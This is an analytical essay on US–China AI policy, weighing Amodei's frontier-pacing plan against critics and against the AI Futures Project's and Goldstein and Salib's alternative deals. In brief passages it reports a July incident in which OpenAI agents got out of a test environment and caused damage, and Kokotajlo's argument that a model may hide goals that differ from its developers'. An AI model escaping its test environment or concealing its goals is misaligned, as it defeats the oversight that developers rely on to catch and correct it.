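Chinese analysts may be too quick to look for a hidden motive. Zhang's ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) says that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to explain American behavior, and often miss how sincerely Americans hold their convictions. At a machine learning conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee with years of experience around AI that Amodei believes democracy is the better system and AI will bring enormous power, so democracies must stay ahead. The attendee was baffled that there was no more to Amodei's thinking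 than that.

Zhang's correction is probably right, but it would not reassure Beijing. A businessman protecting his market might drop the subject once his company was doing well, but that success would give him no reason to stop if he sincerely believed that China's system of government must not lead in the most powerful technology.

### Why Beijing cannot easily tell what the lead is for

Even if the critics are wrong and Amodei wants a lead only to gain time and bargaining power, China's leaders would struggle to find this out.

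International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Each can see roughly what the other is acquiring but not what it intends to do with it, so each prepares for the worse possibility and alarms the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that the dilemma is most dangerous when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI as Amodei describes it.

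The United States would adopt the controls and security measures that Amodei proposes whether it wanted a lead for bargaining or for domination, so China cannot infer from them which one it intends. The difference lies in what American leaders would do later, once they were far ahead, and by then there might be a different president.

American statements could help reassure Beijing, but many do the opposite. In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that companies in democratic countries had built the "tools for AI dominance" and that the present task was largely to avoid squandering the advantage. President Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei wants the lead to widen in the years when he expects AI to matter most. A cautious official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States wants its lead to be largest when it would be most useful against China.

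Amodei also could not settle the matter by explaining himself better, because he does not control what Washington does with the lead. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* summarizes Chinese commentators' argument that a company can choose whether to join a defense program but cannot dictate how the armed forces use its technology. Some of them pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop a promise to pause training new models whenever capabilities reached set danger thresholds. They took it as proof that state priorities always override company ethics. One policy change is weak evidence for such a general claim, and a company can loosen a promise for commercial reasons too. Still, Beijing has to plan for the American government as well as for Amodei.

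Jervis's other condition, that attacking is easier than defending, follows from Amodei's warning that a country a few years behind might be militarily helpless. Amodei wrote this to persuade Americans not to fall behind, but Chinese readers can apply it to their own country. If they believe him, accepting inferiority in return for American promises looks extremely risky, and a government in that position may even be tempted to act before the gap opens. The lead is less frightening if they don't believe him, but it also gives America less leverage.

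China's reaction can then confirm American fears. The United States began sweeping chip controls in October 2022, and by May 2025 China had retaliated with bans on critical minerals and rare earths, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. The essay argues that the most important factor may be whether Beijing or Washington thinks the other is ahead. It considers misunderstanding and escalation the main danger when the two sides are not talking and AI companies work closely with their governments. Americans, likewise, cannot know what China's leaders would do with a lead.

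The slowdown is the one part of the plan that would look different if America were seeking domination, because a country racing for supremacy would be unlikely to ask its best companies to hold back. But the slowdown has some weaknesses as a signal to Beijing. Chinese officials cannot see inside American companies, and the evaluators Amodei wants to place there would not report to them. His rule would also end the slowdown before America lost its lead, and the slowdown would come with tighter controls on China. Amodei's plan does not include an offer to ease some of those controls in return for a verified Chinese slowdown. Such an offer would be a much clearer signal, because a country intent on domination would not want to make it.

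### Critics outside China

Some Western critics with no loyalty to Beijing share parts of this reading. Shultz writes that Amodei sounds as if he is "begging for an AI Cold War", although Amodei denies wanting one. Shultz agrees that the Chinese government uses AI for censorship and predictive policing, and has no doubt that its armed forces use it in alarming ways. But he thinks the United States is the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance, and that Anthropic enthusiastically supports this, apart from a few restrictions it has argued over with the Pentagon. He also considers distillation a commercial problem for Anthropic rather than the national security threat Amodei describes.

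The point about military use supports the Chinese case more than Shultz's complaints about tone do, because the American armed forces already use the best American models. But this is far from proof that the United States would use a larger lead to dominate China.

*A Costly Illusion of Control* contrasts Amodei's later support for staying ahead with his warning in 2017 that an American–Chinese race in AI could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review essay traces the change to a wider shift in American thinking, in which people who had wanted to control computing power to prevent misuse by anyone came to focus on China. Amodei could reply that circumstances have changed, and that pacing is an attempt to avoid the race he warned about. The essay also says that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with its armed forces. Washington disputes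 this, and it would offer limited comfort even if true, since a government can requisition civilian technology, as Chinese commentators argue in the case of Anthropic.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who has written about the AI race with the essay's author, rejects the premise that China would press ahead if America slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls that belief "complete BS". If he is right, Amodei's limit on the slowdown is unnecessary and the controls that protect it cause needless friction. But he and Amodei are both predicting how China would behave in a situation that has not yet arisen. For someone who fears a Chinese lead as much as Amodei does, wrongly assuming that China would not press ahead is worse than causing needless friction.

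Lorenzo Falcucci, the policy adviser who wrote to The Straits Times, accepts that export controls may be sound policy but objects to making them the starting point of a potential partnership. He thinks this gives up political flexibility to gain material leverage. The study he cites, on negative portrayals of adversaries, is mainly relevant to Western publics. If Americans hear for years that China is a grave danger, their leaders may find it harder to win their support for an agreement with China, even one that the American lead in AI helped to secure. Falcucci does not name the study or say how large the effect was, so his letter can support a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

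His alternative is to talk about shared vulnerability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms limitation talks. He suspects that countries may agree more easily on what they all stand to lose than on what each stands to gain. This approach would also suit Beijing better, because it would not have to concede that it was the weaker party. The security dilemma would remain because the controls would still be in place, but American leaders would no longer make it worse each time they explained their policy.

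### Denouncing a plan and negotiating on it

Governments often attack a proposal in public and negotiate on the same subject later. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan to let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme for espionage. Russia signed a treaty based on the idea in 1992, 37 years later and after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Amodei's plan has to work much sooner, before a lead of months or perhaps a year or two runs out.

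Beijing's statements at the time offer better signs. China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of hegemony and threatened countermeasures, but in the same statement it noted that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. It also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. Officials were then preparing talks on frontier AI safety ahead of the presidents' summit on 24 September. China's security services were concerned about the technology too, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

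Criticism can itself be a bargaining move. In late August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, attacked Anthropic and set out conditions for talks in the same post. One condition, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), is that the United States must prove, before any substantive discussion, that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

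The evaluators, common standards and auditing rules in Amodei's plan would partly meet this condition. If Congress made them binding, Washington could show Beijing that American companies were accepting limits before it asked China to accept any. This would give Washington leverage that did not depend on how far ahead those companies were.

Xiao Qian, too, evidently wants an agreement on safety even though she distrusts Anthropic's motives. In June, three months before she accused Amodei of protecting his company, she contributed an essay to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on American and Chinese AI. Her essay's title calls AI safety a subject for cooperation that the two countries should not overlook. Her colleagues at Tsinghua have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since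 October 2019.

The mood among Chinese engineers is less encouraging. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a widely shared blog post, part of which Zhang translates. He expects AI to match his own specialized programming within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models without him, which he describes as joining a "cruel arms race". The American employees who signed the statement on pacing described being in much the same position. But Liu Shengyu also wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but she found overwhelming support for the post in Chinese technical forums and sympathetic coverage in prominent media.

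Forum comments are a poor sample of Chinese engineers, and DeepSeek has not endorsed the post. Still, China's government will probably rely on people like Liu Shengyu to tell it whether frontier models are becoming dangerous. Leicht and Singer hoped Beijing would change its mind once Chinese companies saw catastrophic risks in their own models. The engineers could recognize those risks without Anthropic's help. But if they now see American safety warnings as anti-Chinese ideology, they will be slower to trust American evidence and less willing to recommend an agreement that leaves Anthropic ahead.

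## The case for keeping full speed

Beijing suspects that Amodei's slowdown is a cover for widening the American lead. His most powerful American critics worry instead that slowing down would waste the lead it is supposed to use. If they are right, the United States would enter any negotiation with less leverage than it has now.

### Trump, Sacks and Huang

On 13 September, a day after the essay appeared, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. The next day he wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that America would stay ahead of China, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. *Trump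 says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) describes this as his third such rebuff in three days.

Trump objects to new rules more than to government control. In the same posts he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and his administration had already used such power against Anthropic in June. A White House Accord on Super Intelligence also existed by the end of November. Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

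David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability, not a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies. Under product liability, a company pays for the damage its products cause.

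This is an odd thing to say if a slowdown would hand the lead to China. It makes more sense as a test of whether the companies mean it, and Bolt (2026) took it that way in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, which makes Sacks's suggestion a little less likely.

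The companies have since passed part of the test. On 30 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, as Parekh describes. Sacks was right that they could act without Washington's permission, but it is now harder to argue that they were bluffing. Fourteen days is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and neither step binds a competitor.

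Jensen Huang of Nvidia disputes the danger itself. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt things were out of control, but by mid-September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In the same week he called for developing AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He also suspected AI leaders of having ulterior reasons for their warnings (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

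Huang has a financial stake in the debate, since the chip controls Amodei wants would reduce Nvidia's sales in China. A limit on research computing, one of the pacing methods Amodei floated in September, would also reduce demand in the US. In November Amodei instead endorsed capability thresholds, under which an agency would hold back a model that was too capable for its safeguards. Parekh notes that these would not directly reduce chip demand.

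### The charge that the rules would favor Anthropic

Several conservative commentators think Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Sacks had made a similar argument in July about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He argued that American developers could no longer build on Chinese open models if Washington treated them as tainted by intellectual property theft. His examples were the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines, which both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026).

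The suspicion extends beyond Trump's allies. Amodei's September essay mentions an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), who have little faith in the current administration, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

They have a point about the waiver. If Congress set a limit for every company, the companies would be obeying a law and would have much less need of a waiver for an agreement between them. The legislation Amodei outlined in November mostly takes this route. It also includes terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

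Amodei agrees with Sacks that liability should stay, but doesn't think it is enough. It applies only after something has gone wrong, and no company could pay for the kind of catastrophe Amodei has in mind. It is also poorly suited to the incident that alarmed him, in which the agents that got out of a test environment had not been sold by OpenAI to anyone.

Smaller developers still have reason to worry. Auditing costs are harder for a small company to bear than for a large one, and a rule that lets the authorities recall dangerous models is hard to apply once people have downloaded them. Rules that apply only to highly capable models would spare most small developers, but not those who want to release the most capable open models.

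### Does a lead shrink unless America extends it?

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win the AI race. One is to reach superintelligence first, and the other is to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

A slowdown clearly threatens America's lead. Followers can catch up by copying, hiring and buying, so a leader who slows down loses ground even if the follower does nothing new. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse. Suppose China is six months behind on the same path, and both countries speed up as AI models take over more of the research. The lead stays at six months, but six months will bring far more progress next year than it does now. On that assumption, America would be slowing down just as its lead was about to become much more valuable.

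Critics could even cite Anthropic's May paper, in which the lead that produced leverage was one that kept growing. Full speed seems a more natural way to get a growing lead than a slowdown.

Amodei replies that his slowdown has a limit. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That is true only if companies stop well short of the limit, because the limit would let them use up the whole lead.

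Full speed has not reliably extended the lead either. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July, before anyone had agreed to slow down, Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress how fast the gap was closing. But if it is even partly right, a company that releases a better model also gives its rivals something better to copy. How far ahead America is now, and how much delay that allows, depends on disputed measurements.

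### Will China slow down too?

In January, before he proposed his plan, Amodei himself argued that China would not reciprocate. He wrote that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. He was only slightly more hopeful in September. According to Parekh's summary of his September essay, Amodei considers a ban on AI for bioweapons feasible, but thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is "just on the edge of possible" and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

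The critics and Amodei disagree less than their language suggests, since both expect China to continue for now. The critics conclude that America should not slow down at all, while Amodei thinks it should, but only as much as it safely can on its own.

How much of a slowdown Amodei can accept depends on export controls. Limits on chips hold China back whether or not Beijing agrees to anything, so in principle America could keep its lead without running at full speed. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now answers the objection about China by saying that there are other ways to restrain it and that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three export-control bills in Congress: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

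Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers some support for this. It describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which accepts that China may lag in models for about ten years while it catches up in chipmaking. The post estimates that smuggled chips and stolen technology can keep the gap to one or two years, rather than the four or five it would be without them. If those figures are anywhere near right, better enforcement would add more to the American lead than almost any plausible slowdown would take away. However, they come from a blogger's rough account of Chinese thinking.

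Enforcement is the weak part of the chip export controls. On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Huang about chips that may have reached China through Megaspeed, a customer, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he conceded in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together on it. He and Amodei want some of the same things, at least on smuggling.

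Nathan Leamer, who runs the group Build American AI, argues that controls could also do long-term harm by speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency and pushing other countries towards a separate Chinese chip industry. This would matter less to Amodei, who cares most about the next three to five years, than to someone thinking about the 2040s.

### Does the best model matter most?

Leamer's main argument is about adoption, meaning how many businesses, governments and developers use a country's AI. He wrote The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* in May, in response to Anthropic's policy paper rather than the slowdown. He says most companies need a model that does the job, that they can afford and that they can adapt, not the best one available. In his example, a model with 80% of the capability at 20% of the cost will win far more customers than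 an expensive one that is marginally better.

He fears that China will flood the world with AI that is good enough and become the default supplier. Customers would build their products around its models, developers would learn its tools, and governments would come to rely on its infrastructure. America would then lose influence even if its companies still had the best models. Similarly, the first principle in Huang's Senate statement is that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology.

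To show how widely Chinese models are used, Leavy says people downloaded the open-weight model Qwen three billion times in six months. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since they are free and one developer or automated system can download a model many times. But two well-known American companies chose to build on Kimi when they had alternatives, which is stronger evidence.

In its paper, Anthropic treated domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts and conceded that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", but it still ranked intelligence first. Bauschard, from a different political direction, asks why anyone should treat models as decisive while giving little weight to manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and deployment.

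Leamer is probably right about ordinary commerce, but his argument does not support full speed at the frontier. If most customers are happy with 80% of the best model's capability, America should lose few of them by improving its best model a few months later. China's gains in open models came while American companies were going as fast as they could, and those companies mostly kept their best models closed. To win these customers, America would need cheaper models, more open ones, or both. Developers could still work on these during a slowdown at the frontier, as long as the rules did not cover less capable models.

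The argument counts more heavily against Amodei's idea of leverage. If Chinese companies can sell good-enough AI worldwide, Beijing loses less by refusing a deal, however far ahead the best American model is. Having the best model matters more in areas such as finding unknown software flaws, where second best may not be good enough. To give the US leverage, a lead would have to worry Beijing in those areas.

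### Whether America would control what it had won

The underlying disagreement is about whether there is any reason to slow down. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, Huang listed failed predictions: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would write 90% of code within 6 to 12 months, and that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Trump then phoned in and called the whole thing a hoax, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

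The list is a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weaker evidence that nothing will go wrong. The forecast about code may have been wrong mostly about timing, since Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code by June.

Huang's technical argument is better. He describes recursive self-improvement as a collection of ordinary engineering methods, including reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data. He says a company can use them internally but must evaluate and test a product before releasing it, and that these controls keep the process from spiraling. The July incident is a problem for this view because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, so checks before release would have come too late. That is one reason Amodei wants companies to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally.

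If self-improvement does outrun developers' control, as Amodei fears, a longer lead might be worth very little. The armed forces could not rely on a model that pursued its own aims, and a company could not safely sell it. Bauschard also raises this problem for Amodei's argument, asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong.

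Huang puts the risk at zero, so for him even a small loss of American advantage is too much. Someone who puts it at roughly 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, would give up much of the lead to reduce it. They could disagree about how fast to go even if they agreed on every fact about China.

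## Two other routes to a deal: pausing first, or threatening to throttle China's progress

Amodei's critics in the Trump administration reject a slowdown altogether. Others share his aim of an agreement with China but think his plan takes the steps in the wrong order or gives the United States too little to bargain with. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States to pause first and negotiate afterwards. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib want the United States to be ready to hold back China's AI progress unless China agrees to slow down too.

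Both proposals aim for a sweeping agreement to slow AI. Two days before the presidents' summit in September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that such an agreement was unlikely and that there was more room for narrow cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

### Why the AI Futures Project would pause first

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the result is either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group responded to Amodei's November essay within a day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, but disagrees with him about strategy.

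Lifland and Amodei differ first on how much time safety requires. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that good choices at home could make the risk very small without China's help. Lifland admits that Amodei does not say this, though Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly in that essay. Lifland thinks developers need to slow down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. If so, slowing down within the lead would not provide enough time, and safety would depend almost entirely on reaching an agreement with China.

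Kokotajlo gave some reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July. A model clever enough to notice that its goals differ from its developers' may hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot count on finding and fixing every fault. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training, and the delays would add up. Kokotajlo is not sure that human researchers could solve the problem even in a decade, although he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years. Nobody knows how much alignment work remains, so both men are guessing, and Kokotajlo's reasons don't prove that Amodei's extra year or two is too short.

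Amodei and Lifland also disagree about pausing, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the United States should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and even then should go as slowly as it can without losing.

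The group arrived at this order recently. The AI Futures Project's July scenario, *AI 2040*, has the United States and China make a deal before there is any serious regulation at home. By the end of that month, Kokotajlo thought America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In August, the project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that members still disagreed about whether it was worth slowing down aggressively right away.

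The August post also describes how a pause could work. The government would require AI companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments, so the companies would still earn money. The group considers this a stopgap because companies might cheat a little by generating training data in advance, and their engineers would still find more efficient ways to run models.

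Companies could later resume research under a looser limit. In one version, they would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, which they would have to publish. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, but companies would have little reason to pay for better capabilities that they had to share with competitors.

The AI Futures Project argues that if America paused first, China might follow without a formal agreement, since it may want safe AI too. A skeptic would object that China would wait instead, because it would already have American restraint without conceding anything. But the AI Futures Project also argues that Chinese developers rely so heavily on American models and algorithms that they would need about a year to catch up if America halted. America could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

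The group's best reply is about theft. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if they continue at full speed, China might steal a superhuman model soon after they build it. A pause spent on security could leave America with a larger lead when the lead matters most. This would work without Chinese goodwill, but only if the companies used the pause to improve their security, which a rule about compute would not make them do.

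The signaling argument is weaker, because Beijing could not check that American companies had really stopped training. Kokotajlo recognizes a version of this problem. In his group's short scenarios about failed negotiations, the talks break down because the United States will not let China check American compliance. A pause would be a much stronger signal if inspectors China trusted could observe it, but so far neither Amodei nor the AI Futures Project has proposed such inspections for the period before a deal.

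### Plan A: letting China catch up under inspection

The group's preferred deal is Plan A, written as a year-by-year story. The group has America make wise decisions in the story and tries to make every other country behave realistically, including by cheating when that benefits them. It calls the plan a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan has roughly five steps.

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
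2. They locate the existing chips and move them to data centers that both countries can inspect. The authors expect them to find about 98.5% of the chips.
3. They forbid rapid self-improvement and raise a common ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. Companies publish how they train their models but do not release the models' files.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in closely guarded data centers.
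5. If that work succeeds, they go on to superintelligence in about 2040. If it does not, the pause can continue.

Other countries with AI programs or parts of the chip supply chain join along the way. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, more like the American and Soviet staffs who coordinated the war against Germany than like diplomats who sign a treaty and go home.

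The most unusual part of the plan is called mutually assured compute destruction. Both countries would keep building data centers during the deal, so if it collapsed they could race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. To prevent this, each country would give the other the means to destroy its new data centers, either by installing kill switches or by building them on neutral ground. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centers on those terms. Mowshowitz thinks they might if the money was good enough.

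Under Plan A the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because China could read how American companies train their models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is a serious concession and part of the reason China might accept. America would keep its lead in compute and use the deal to secure part of it. He has no firm view on the exact balance and expects the two governments to haggle over it.

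China would give up secrecy and the chance of winning the race. But it is currently behind, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Amodei wants America to keep its lead, and preferably widen it, while it bargains, whereas in Plan A the United States gives up part of its lead in return for time.

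Kokotajlo's first reason for America to trade away its lead is that nobody can reliably control superintelligence yet. He offers two more for officials who do not believe this. Whoever commanded a superintelligent workforce, whether a president or a company's chief executive, could end American democracy, and a country that expected to become powerless might start a war first. The argument about democracy directly challenges Amodei, who sees an AI lead mainly as protection for democracies.

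The main objection to Plan A is political. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a Substack critique, argues that the scenario assumes the political change Plan A needs, and so does not really test the plan. The scenario's writers do not expect that change either. According to the critique, they individually put the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The interview with Kokotajlo gives slightly higher odds, 5–20%, for Plan A or something like it.

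Kokotajlo replies that people have repeatedly misjudged how quickly the range of acceptable policies can shift, and that AI itself will keep shifting it. The events of 2026 support this somewhat, since few people would have predicted that Washington would force Anthropic to suspend two of its models. But they do not show that American politicians would let China inspect American data centers. Kokotajlo's reply also does little to address the 48%. Plan A prepares for failure with a deal that can achieve its purpose in about a decade and would leave less compute for a race if it ended early. Even if Plan A went ahead, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

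### Plan S and Plan B

Lifland is willing to negotiate for either Plan A or Plan S, a much stricter deal. The AI Futures Project sums up Plan S as "shut it all down" and refers readers to a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely.

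The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. The main limit would be on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. This is very strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was trained with about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

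To enforce the limit, the coalition would track chips from the factory and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored sites. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their efforts to build superintelligence.

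Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That would be a considerable gain for China. The United States has far more compute, but that advantage would matter little for training if neither country could use more than a small part of what it already has. Unlike under Plan A, China would not see American methods or get the enormous economic growth that Plan A predicts.

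The AI Futures Project doubts that governments would sign the ban in Plan S or keep to it for decades, so it does not recommend Plan S over Plan A. Nate Soares, of the institute that drafted the treaty, thinks Plan A has a worse flaw, which is that people who use AIs to solve alignment will probably converge on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He still sees some hope in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The two groups have fairly similar views, and in the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

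Plan B applies if negotiations fail. The United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down to gain more time. Kokotajlo says this could include sabotaging Chinese AI projects.

The group also describes a Plan C, "burn the lead", in which America slows down only as much as it can while still beating China. This is almost exactly Amodei's rule. Kokotajlo objects that Plan C's safeguards can never be very strict, because they cannot delay development by more than a few months. Amodei wants to loosen this limit with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. That brings his plan somewhat closer to Plan B, although he does not propose sabotage.

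The obvious danger in Plan B is that sabotage could provoke the war between great powers that Plan A is partly meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project would accept Plan B only as a fallback. But if Beijing knows about it, Plan B is also a threat, even if American negotiators never mention it.

### The threat to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in October 2026 by the national security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". They conclude that the United States must be prepared to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's progress.

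After DeepSeek's R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, Goldstein and Salib (2025), neither of whom is a China hawk, argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was international collaboration.

Throttling China means deliberately holding back its progress in AI. Restricting chips is the obvious way to do this, because American export controls already cover them, but the other measures Amodei wants would also work. The essay, subtitled *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, treats the throttling as something to trade, so America would have to give it up once China agreed to pacing. Amodei would instead hold China back while asking for an agreement, and he has suggested that the controls would stay.

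Under the deal, China and the United States would both pace their AI development. In return, China would gain a slower American rival, freedom from the throttling, and a chance of eventually catching up.

It is hard to say how good that chance has to be. Washington would give up the least by promising only not to tighten the controls further. But if America really has about nine times as much compute, that promise could leave China second for good, and by Goldstein and Salib's premise China would refuse it. A better offer would be to lift the controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping its side of the deal. Sharing research, as in Plan A, would go further.

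The premise is a prediction about Chinese leaders, and it could be wrong, since weaker countries have sometimes accepted unequal terms. But it fits the main Chinese complaint about Amodei's argument, that China would have to cooperate on safety while America kept it behind. If Goldstein and Salib are right, widening the lead would not produce a pacing agreement unless America also offered China a way to catch up.

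The main objection to their plan is that China might not believe the threat or the promise that goes with it. Washington has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 for reasons unrelated to a pacing deal, so Chinese leaders could expect the restrictions to continue whatever they signed. They could also doubt that tougher restrictions would work, given how many chips get past the current ones.

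Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, outlines two directions for American technology controls, a transactional approach with China or robust enforcement. Rhodium considers a middle path more likely than either. Goldstein and Salib's proposal needs strict enforcement to make the threat believable and a willingness to trade to make the promise believable. A middle path could easily provide too little of each, with controls loose enough for China to tolerate but too popular in Congress for a president to bargain away.

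In the plan's defense, the chip controls are weakly enforced, so Washington can still threaten to make them much tighter. Conditional pressure should also alarm Beijing less than permanent pressure, because China would have a way to end it. For that to work, American officials would need to say in advance what China must do and which restrictions they would then lift. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has presented the controls that way.

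### How the plans compare

| | Amodei's plan | Pausing first | Threatening to throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | American companies slow down, by no more than their lead | The United States pauses AI research and development | The United States prepares the threat; both countries then pace together |
| What does America offer? | Its own restraint, with export controls still in place | Under Plan A, its lead in algorithms; under Plan S, its whole technological lead | Its own restraint, an end to throttling, and a deal that does not keep China second |
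| What does it threaten? | By implication, a return to full speed | Renewed development and efforts to slow China | To hold back China's progress |
| What if China refuses? | The slowdown ends when the lead runs out | America resumes as slowly as it safely can and follows Plan B | America has to carry out the threat |

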